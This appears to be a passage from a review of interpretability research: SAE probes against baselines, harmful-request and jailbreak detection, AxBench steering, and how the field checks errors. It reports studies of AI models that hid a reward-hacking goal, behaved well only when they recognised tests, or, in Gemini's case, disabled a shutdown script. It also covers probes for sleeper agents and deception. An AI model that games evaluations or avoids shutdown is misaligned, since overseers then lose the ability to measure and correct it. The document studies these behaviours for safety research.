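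An ordinary probe learns from all the activations at the last token of a text. To build an SAE probe, the researchers converted those activations into SAE features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on them. They expected this to help when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

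The researchers designed the comparison around the choice a practitioner would face. A practitioner with five standard methods would train all of them, pick the one that does best on a validation set, and use it on new data. The researchers measured how well the chosen method did on the new data, then added SAE probes to the options and measured again. This prevents the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the final test.

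With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe looked best on the validation examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having the option slightly lowered the average score on new data. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 per cent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
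- They changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by translating it.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these settings. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the kind of text changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

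The team also checked why Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic study used one dataset and took each feature's highest value across the text, not its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probes 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. They then built a better baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. Most of the apparent gain had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with baseline probes that used only the last token.

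Better baselines also changed the team's conclusions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post that follows up an earlier one, describes their results as "substantially more negative" than before. For instance, they had used an SAE to discover a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, in which the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation.

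One result favours SAEs. A single feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25 per cent of the 1,000 sentences checked. On those sentences, the feature did much better than an ordinary probe. Part of this gap comes from the choice of test sentences, because the probe was trained on the original labels and the test included only sentences whose labels were probably wrong. On the full set of corrected labels, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate.

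Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point. They note that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only a little, so a poor score does not prove that an SAE has found the wrong features. They also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful intent

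In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a similar failure on a task closer to AI safety. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals.

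An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A probe based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe based on about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples than the linear probe. The team had predicted the opposite, for the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

To make the comparison fairer, the team trained the SAEs further on chat data, because the original SAEs had not learned from the model's own chat responses. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar examples, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding some of the relevant information.

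Smith and colleagues are unsure why their prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would have struggled. Or the SAEs may have missed the right concepts or represented them badly. Smith and colleagues concluded that the result counted against SAEs as a practical tool either way.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the dataset, a benefit the scores do not measure. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so the ordinary probe's success was partly due to the SAE. They thought they might have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

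### AxBench

Researchers use directions in a model's activations for steering as well as detection. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both. Several members of the team belonged to the Stanford group that had replied to Makelov's paper on interpretability illusions.

AxBench took 500 concepts from the public labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, it used a language model to write texts that expressed the concept and compared them with ordinary responses. The methods had 144 training examples per concept. The detection test also included near misses, which were texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

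For steering, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers tried to make it bring in the concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method gets no credit for producing nonsense that contains the concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

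| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
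| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the simple subtraction of averages that the newcomer used in the invented anger project. It had the highest detection score, although the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically indistinguishable from it. Prompting was the best steering method on average. For this method, a language model wrote an instruction, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. LoReFT did about as well as prompting on the smaller model but much worse on the larger one.

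The two SAE rows suggest that poor labels caused much of the failure at detection. Choosing a feature with the training examples instead of its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, and Wu and colleagues accept that the labels were partly responsible. But better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly, so steering with a direction that tracks a concept does not necessarily produce that concept.

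The word-count baseline's result also makes the detection test weaker evidence about models' internals. The baseline uses no information from the network, yet it scored 0.914 because the AI-written texts for each concept tend to share distinctive words. Training and test texts came from the same source, which probably helped every method that learned from the examples.

### Results from 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench. They used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, and with these features SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. They conclude that the original comparison underestimated SAEs.

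This is a large improvement, since LoRA's AxBench score was nearly four times that of SAEs and well above that of difference in means. Prompting still scored well above LoRA, so the new result does not show that SAEs are the best way to steer a model. The procedure also gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they could find useful directions without labelled examples. This may matter little to people who already have an SAE, since they can reuse it for many concepts.

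Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes tests of AI agents that investigate other models. Some agents could use tools that examine activations, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. These agents did not clearly outperform agents that only wrote prompts and studied the answers.

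### Where internal methods have helped

The case for internal methods is strongest for questions that are hard to answer from a model's behaviour alone. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted its training process would reward, including answers that exploited flaws in that process. They then challenged four teams to find this hidden goal. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed.

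The game shows that outsiders can find a hidden goal, but it is weak evidence for SAEs. The three successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, so either could explain their advantage. Marks and colleagues found that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have mattered. A cleaner test would give every team the same data and let only half examine the model's internals.

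Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better candidate for something prompting could not easily do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to zero, partly because it had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Writing tests realistic enough that such a model doesn't recognise them is difficult and will probably get harder. The method was simple, though. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Researchers also have to check that steering reveals bad behaviour rather than creating it.

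In a MATS project on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), every training example contained a misleading cue, so filtering the data could not have solved the problem. The researchers were also not allowed to change the data. They instead removed the directions for the unwanted concept from the activations during training, which stopped the model from learning it.

SAEs have also revealed things that nobody was looking for. Researchers studying why models invent facts found features that responded to people and places the model could recall facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined, or refuse a question it could normally answer. A probe could have detected the same distinction, but only if someone had thought to collect examples of known and unknown names. Google DeepMind's team now considers SAEs a powerful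 tool for this kind of discovery, and recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

Linear probes are the most promising internal method for everyday monitoring. A probe needs a few thousand multiplications per token, while the monitored model already performs billions. Smith and colleagues expect that developers could use probes now to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute. In another experiment, researchers used probes to detect sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears.

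In AxBench, a probe was only slightly better at detection than asking a language model or counting words, so its main advantage over the language model is that it takes less compute. Its accuracy may also fall on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model has openly written that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives without writing this down.

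### How the results changed practice

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. They based this on their own experiment and on work by others. Other groups had found that SAEs performed poorly at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that ordinary probes were better at detecting deception. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, good examples of them beating baselines should be easier to find. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still wanted some people to study why they fail and how to fix them.

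By December 2025 the team had broadened this into a new approach for all its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complicated only when those fail. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using the Sonnet work as his example.

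The team had followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it, though some people might have seen its behaviour as a drive for self-preservation. When they told it that shutting down took priority over the problems, it always complied. They ended the investigation without examining its activations.

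This makes useful work more accessible to newcomers, because prompts and probes need little computing power. It also makes a common kind of project, training a new SAE and reporting a lower reconstruction error, harder to justify without explaining what the improvement lets people do.

### Task scores and scientific understanding

The December post argues that researchers need objective tasks because they easily fool themselves. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on two measures: how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used. A perfect score would have been meaningful, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant for understanding a model. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what it hoped. Testing SAEs on practical tasks taught the team far more.

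They call these proxy tasks, because success on a current model stands in for the real aim, usually making future models safe. A task can also test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop it, then test the prediction. For open-ended work, the team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that would confirm the findings. If they can't find one, the team advises moving on. The team acknowledges that people can optimise for a proxy so hard that it stops measuring what they care about.

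According to the team, researchers who recommend a method have to show that it beats the alternatives, while those who explain a behaviour mainly have to show that their explanation makes correct predictions that are not obvious. In circuit research, the claim that certain attention heads store the order of two names can be true even if a prompt changes the model's answer more easily. But researchers who claim that finding those heads is a good way to control the model do need to compare it with prompting.

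One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the AI Alignment Forum repeated an argument, which others had illustrated with Galileo, that judging research by its foreseeable impact steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter also worried that a new generation of safety researchers would settle for small improvements without knowing that anyone had aimed higher. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risks from AI. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created those risks.

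*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability research compete with methods that avoid the extra work of studying a model's internals. It predicts that the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. The post recommends choosing one aim, either understanding the model or improving the score.

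Lindsey's way of working gives this objection some support. His team usually starts with a vague question and follows its curiosity, and he finds objective tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide. The Sonnet result began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Scoring directions by how much misbehaviour they produced would have been a mistake, because the researchers wanted an accurate measurement of misbehaviour, not the highest possible figure. But Google DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has two advantages most newcomers lack: unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting findings are easier to come by.

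Supporters of ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of how a model works, also want measurable progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they would start with lenient tests of whether feature labels and circuits are accurate, and make the tests stricter as methods improve. Their main argument is that partial understanding cannot rule out a danger hidden in the unexplained part of the model. Google DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time, but wants to judge it by its results on tasks.

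The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long a line of research should continue without a practical result. The 2025 comparisons cannot settle that. They are strong evidence that SAEs of that period were no better than probes or prompts as everyday tools, but much weaker evidence about what a fuller theory of neural networks would eventually make possible.

### What is still missing

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, names evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. Researchers still have no widely accepted standard for comparing methods. They judge SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error and circuits by measures such as faithfulness, so gains in one are hard to compare with gains in the other. The shared competition of 2025 provided a common test for locating the important parts of a model, but not for most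 other uses.

The review proposes five things to measure, including how stable an explanation is and whether it passes causal tests, but nobody has yet turned all five into a shared benchmark. It suggests combining artificial tasks whose mechanisms are known with tests of real behaviour, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Some of the difficulty is conceptual, because researchers disagree about whether a network has a single correct explanation and about how to compare methods fairly when they serve different purposes.

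The review also says that many papers rely on the largely untested assumption that knowing how a model works will make it safer. To test it, researchers would have to use interpretability methods for a task such as finding dangerous capabilities, and check whether people could have done it just as well without them.

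## Whether newcomers are the source of the problem

Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced much of the work that later lost to simple baselines or failed a null control, so newcomers cannot be responsible for all of the field's errors. They could still make more errors than professionals do. There are three main explanations for the errors, and each predicts something different:

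- Inexperience. Newcomers don't know the checks that professionals have learned to run. If so, they should make more errors than professionals who use the same methods, and the gap should shrink with training.
- Incentives. A fast-growing subject rewards quick and exciting results. If so, most errors should make a finding look stronger than it is, and professionals who compete for attention should make them too.
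- Misleading methods. The standard tools give convincing results even when there is nothing to find. If so, careful experts should make the same errors as beginners until someone finds a better control.

Inexperience, misleading methods and pressure to publish can all contribute at once. A beginner is less likely to notice that a method is misleading, and one who needs a publication has less reason to look for the flaw.

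### The evidence for inexperience

Lan and colleagues write that studies by leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checks, while the wider community lacks that assurance. They fear that studies of uncertain quality could overwhelm the field. The difference in checking is plausible, because someone in a large laboratory can ask a colleague to rerun an experiment before release, which someone working alone usually can't do. But they cite two expert papers in support, one of them led by Nanda, which is too few to show how often experts are wrong.

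Their opening example, the dispute over group multiplication, also fits the claim poorly, because both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review and Nanda was an author of one.

Mentors describe errors typical of beginners. Nanda, for example, warns of needlessly elaborate theories and early overconfidence. But mentors see beginners' work in draft and most professionals' work only when it is finished, so they can describe beginners' mistakes accurately without knowing how much more common those mistakes are among beginners.

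The published record has a similar bias. Suppose a laboratory tries ten ideas, finds internally that nine are wrong, and publishes the tenth, while ten newcomers try the same ideas and each posts the result. The laboratory's record will look far better, even though its researchers had just as many bad ideas. The difference would come from checking before publication, as Lan and colleagues suggest, and the newcomers might do equally well if they had someone to check their work.

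### How to measure the difference

Determining whether newcomers make more errors than professionals requires a direct comparison of error rates, because mentors' impressions and a few examples are not enough. A fair comparison would sample claims at random from both groups' work, matched by method, topic and year. Independent researchers would then rerun each analysis without knowing who wrote it, using checks chosen in advance, such as testing on new data and comparing the results with a null control and a baseline.

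The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50 per cent of newcomers' claims fail, compared with 30 per cent of professionals'. With about 90 claims from each group, the study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. With 20 from each, it would miss the difference about three times in four.

Even a clear gap between newcomers and experienced researchers could not be attributed to inexperience alone, since newcomers may also be under more pressure to publish. An experiment could separate inexperience from incentives by giving both groups the same networks, built with known mechanisms. Half of each group would earn a bonus for being right, and the other half for the finding that most impressed a panel who did not know the answers. If newcomers did worse under both schemes, inexperience would be a likely cause.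 If both groups made more errors when paid to impress, incentives would matter. If nearly everyone gave the same wrong answer, the most likely cause would be the method they used.

### The same faults in professional work

Casper directed his four criticisms mainly at well-known researchers in leading laboratories and universities. In another post in the same series, he criticised a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers for judging a technique by how easily people could form a hypothesis about what each neuron did, since an easily formed hypothesis can still be wrong. He also criticised a paper he had co-written for relying solely on proxy measures.

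He worried that hand-picked examples would prove little, so he also looked for a less biased sample. He searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2021, the latest year with a full list, for titles containing "interpretability", and found four:

- One studied how much individual training examples influence a type of image model. It compared its method with no baseline.
- One proposed a formal language for describing models. Its only experiments measured how long a program took to check statements about decision trees.
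- One highlighted the parts of an image that a network relied on. Its authors judged from the pictures that their method was "obviously" better.
- One trained networks to give clearer saliency maps. Its authors measured the improvement, but compared their method only with a random baseline.

Casper concluded that none of the four had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling.

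Four papers are too few to show how common weak evaluation was. If only half of all such papers were badly evaluated, four chosen at random would all be bad about 6 per cent of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The sample is therefore compatible with a problem that affects nearly every paper or only a little over half. Casper was the only judge, and he applied a demanding standard that the theoretical paper was not written to meet. None of the four was a study of circuits, and he did not compare them with work by newcomers. The four papers do show that a leading conference was accepting weakly evaluated work before the influx of newcomers that began in 2022.

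Other results fit the explanation that the methods mislead everyone. Expertise gave people no advantage in the experiment by Borowski's team, and OpenAI's scoring method overrated neuron labels whoever used it. People in training also corrected some of the errors. Makelov, Lange and the MATS participants on Kantamneni's team had an experienced supervisor, Nanda, so they are not typical newcomers, but they did not cause the errors they found.

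### The argument over neurons in 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a well-known professional at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a long, informal web essay and faced several of the complaints that critics make about newcomers. He previously worked at OpenAI, where he and Olah helped start the study of circuits. In the essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can understand most individual neurons directly, without first training an SAE to separate their meanings.

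The field had turned away from neurons partly because of examples that Cammarata had helped to publish. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image network in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took it as evidence of superposition, thinking that the network had stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit they showed, and he has never seen another or heard of a published one.

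He and Olah had therefore drawn a general conclusion from one case. His new reading is still disputed, but his two readings of that circuit cannot both be right, so an expert published a mistaken one. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the mistake, especially if the later reading is the wrong one.

Cammarata also retrained the image network with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he puts the figure at 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated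 job when negative could therefore count as two poles with one job each.

In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and different models may explain much of the change, but the definition of "interpretable" matters too. He admits that the share depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these as related meanings, but a stricter judge might consider them separate. He kept the figures because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

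#### Praise and objections

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis, but some readers were much less cautious. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman praised it and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Other researchers objected, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall state of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are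 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can name what most neurons respond to without knowing how the neurons work together.

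The complaint about rediscovery applies in part. Other researchers had already found neuron circuits as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features. They had also found that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured neurons at the wrong point in the network. Cammarata himself traces one of his main ideas, that a neuron's meanings grow out of one another during training, to a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper he worked on. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

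Most of the formal evidence came later. Goodfire published its technical paper on 10 November, 26 days after the essay, which had been in the news for weeks by then. The paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), compares neurons with random directions and tests whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour.

Two pseudonymous writers on LessWrong then questioned how far the results would generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which texts Goodfire had used. The writer suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposed checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a baseline of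 just reading the prompt.

The other objection concerned a test on a single model. Tigges and colleagues had kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how poor its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. Larger models therefore look simpler when judged by the share of neurons needed, but more complicated when judged by the number, which is what a person trying to trace a calculation has to deal with.

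#### Anthropic's results

Anthropic published related work on 23 November, and the paper's first author took part in the company's fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

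This supports Cammarata's general view, but he estimated how many jobs a neuron has across all inputs, whereas they asked whether it does two unrelated things at once. A neuron could have several unrelated jobs and do only one at a time. One of their example neurons adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings, when the text concerns the Gospel writer and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatic label based on what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

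*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with simpler methods for detecting harmful text. It reports that neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The result is modest, and the paper includes the comparison with a trained classifier that critics often find missing.

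### Incentives

Many of a field's published findings can be false even if every author is honest and competent. Suppose 100 researchers each test a different idea, and only ten of the ideas are true. Their test detects 80 per cent of true ideas and wrongly supports 10 per cent of false ones, so they get eight correct positive results and nine false ones. If they publish only positive results, more than half of the published findings are false. The calculation is the same for newcomers and professionals.

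Newcomers have a particular reason to publish positive results because, as Nanda tells them, public research is their best credential. A newcomer who spends three months finding out that an idea is wrong has learned something useful, but may have little that would impress an employer. AI agents that can run experiments and draft papers make it easier to try many ideas and write up the best-looking one.

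Professionals compete for different rewards, and they follow fads too, as Nanda has admitted doing. Goodfire had a commercial interest in how people received its research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it. This shows that informal interpretability research can now matter to very large companies, but it is not evidence that money influenced the essay, whose author openly described its weak points.

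Criticism usually attracts less attention. The two LessWrong posts about Goodfire's results drew no comments at first, while the essay had drawn praise from the head of OpenAI. But negative results can be influential. Smith and colleagues' result on SAEs, for example, was influential at Google DeepMind. They already had secure jobs and a reputation, so a negative result was less of a career risk for them than it might have been for someone looking for a first job.

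### Deference to famous researchers

Hendrycks also blames the community's culture. In a forum comment, he thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, since most people "pivot quietly", and urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture". He named Olah as the example and argued that one approach had dominated for years even though its disappointing results were foreseeable. Hendrycks had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, so he was not a neutral observer.

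Many readers disagreed, and Hendrycks added a note saying this surprised him. One commenter considered hero worship a fault of society in general but thought it could be healthy as motivation. Another defended the belief that a few people have far more influence than others, and valued the community for recognising it. However, this commenter agreed that the community might give too much weight to curiosity and theory and too little to simple baselines.

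Nanda, Potts and Hilton all publicly disagreed with Cammarata, a founder of the subject, within days of his essay, which is some evidence against simple deference. The history of the car and dog circuit is better evidence for deference. By Cammarata's account, examples like it convinced much of the field, and about seven years passed before he publicly withdrew his interpretation. Readers may have trusted the circuit because of who had found it. They may also have had little to gain from rechecking a result that most of their colleagues already accepted, in which case incentives explain the delay as well as deference does.

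## Whether reviewers, forums and replications catch the errors

Cammarata withdrew his interpretation of the car and dog circuit about seven years after he and Olah found it. A forum comment, a workshop reviewer, a shared benchmark or a replication might have raised doubts sooner. These checks test different parts of the work. For instance, a result can pass review and still fail a replication, because reviewers mostly read the paper, while replicators have to rerun the experiment.

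### Forum comments and votes

Forum readers can respond within hours. In *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?* (2024), a thread under the announcement of the ICML workshop, the developer of comgra, a program for inspecting neural networks, asked whether a paper about it would fit. The developer mentioned finding one comparable tool, TransformerLens. Before there was a paper to review, other users named five more tools to discuss as related work and suggested giving examples of tasks that comgra made easier.

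Readers have caught more serious problems too. One noticed how closely causal scrubbing resembled the earlier method of Geiger's group, and inneratom-ai tested Goodfire's claim about neurons on 23 other models. But these checks are voluntary, so a post with few readers may never get one. Suppose each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of rerunning a post's experiment. If a well-known researcher's post has 1,000 readers, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a newcomer's post has 50 readers, the chance is about 5 per cent, regardless of the quality of either post. A check is less likely if readers trust a famous name or assume that someone else has already done one.

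Votes on LessWrong, which add up to a score called karma, are a poor way to catch errors. *zroe1's Shortform* reports trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. It describes one with more than 100 karma as "mostly false" and says its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Voters who just read the text and look at the charts could easily miss a fault like that.

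Readers cannot check this accusation either, because zroe1 declined to name the paper when a commenter asked. The paper may not have been about interpretability. Another commenter advised writing to the authors first, since a replication can fail because the replicator missed a detail. A third offered $500 for a public replication, half for an honest attempt and half if a third party agreed that the paper had failed to replicate.

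In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a later plan for a replication team, zroe1 argues against relying on comment sections, which work only if outsiders study a paper closely and its authors then accept valid criticism and revise it. zroe1 thinks the first condition is unrealistic and the second often is too. Someone with 50 papers, for example, would have to answer critics of all of them for years.

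Useful comments are also hard to find later. Lan and colleagues point out that they are scattered across forum posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, some of which may disappear. In a LessWrong discussion of why replications are rare, one participant described repeating a well-known AI safety experiment after removing a suspicious group of training examples. The effect persisted, but the participant had reported this only in a Twitter comment.

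### Workshop review

The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop invited much of the work that the critics wanted. In their call for papers, they welcomed "rigorous negative results" and applications that held up in a fair comparison with linear probes or fine-tuning. They also suggested topics such as mistakes in past work, how to avoid interpretability illusions, and whether a mechanistic method could beat strong alternatives in a "fair fight".

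Their criteria were more general: originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop. Reviewers did not know who had written a paper, which limits the deference to famous names that Hendrycks complained about. Authors had four or eight pages, plus an appendix of any length that reviewers did not have to read. Nanda tells authors who are short of space to put their randomly chosen examples in an appendix. If an author did this, reviewers could follow the workshop's rules without checking whether the examples supported the paper's claim.

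The organisers accepted 93 of 143 submissions, or 65 per cent. That rate is reasonable for a workshop, where people go partly to discuss unfinished work, but it makes acceptance weak evidence that a result is right. Suppose 60 per cent of the submissions were sound, and reviewers accepted 75 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest. They would accept 65 per cent overall, and 69 per cent of the accepted papers would be sound, nine points more than among all submissions.

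The organisers did reward work on testing. They gave third prize to Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests for circuits. They also gave honourable mentions to a paper on the problems of counterfactual methods and to one on measuring progress in the techniques behind SAEs.

Nanda wrote on behalf of the organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop that they welcomed any submission that could "convincingly argue" why it furthered the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop newsletter, 2025). They also asked anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as a reviewer, so a newcomer with one paper could offer to judge other people's. Such a reviewer may know the current tools well but not the older research on probes, and so may not notice when a submission repeats an earlier finding.

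*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed work at any stage and again appealed for reviewers. Submissions closed on 8 May and decisions were due on 12 June. If each of the 801 submissions received three reviews, the organisers would have needed about 2,400 reviews in five weeks. Few volunteers would have had time to rerun an experiment on that schedule.

Both ICML workshops were non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could also submit the same paper to a conference. A second set of reviewers might then find the errors, but conference reviewers accepted both of the conflicting explanations of group multiplication.

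MINT, another 2024 workshop on a neighbouring subject, was more open about its reviews. In the *Call for Papers* (2024), the organisers asked reviewers to comment on relevance, originality, clarity and reproducibility, and warned them that reviews of accepted papers would become public. Readers could then see reviewers' concerns about accepted papers, but not the errors that led to rejections, which might be more useful to a beginner.

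### BlackboxNLP and a common benchmark

The older community opened its workshop to the newer one. BlackboxNLP (2023) listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics and accepted 29 full papers and 17 short abstracts. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) also invited work on how to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Full papers had to report finished results and go through anonymous review. Two-page abstracts could describe work in progress, and the organisers did not select them by anonymous review, so work presented at BlackboxNLP may not have gone through it.

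BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) judged methods by score rather than by opinion. Teams developed their methods on public data and could enter the leaderboard at most twice a week. The organisers then scored the entries on private test examples. These rules limit how far a team can tune its method to the test.

Four teams entered ten methods. Eight of the methods looked for circuits, and Arad and colleagues judged them on two measures, both based on faithfulness. They calculated faithfulness by dividing a circuit's preference for the right answer by the full model's, after subtracting from both the preference that remains when everything is disabled. They did this for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's connections. The performance score is the area under the resulting curve, so it rises as circuits prefer the right answer more strongly. The distance score is the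 area between the curve and 1, and a lower score is better because it means the circuits behave more like the model. If every circuit preferred the right answer twice as strongly as the model did, the method would score well on performance, at about 2, but badly on distance, at about 1.

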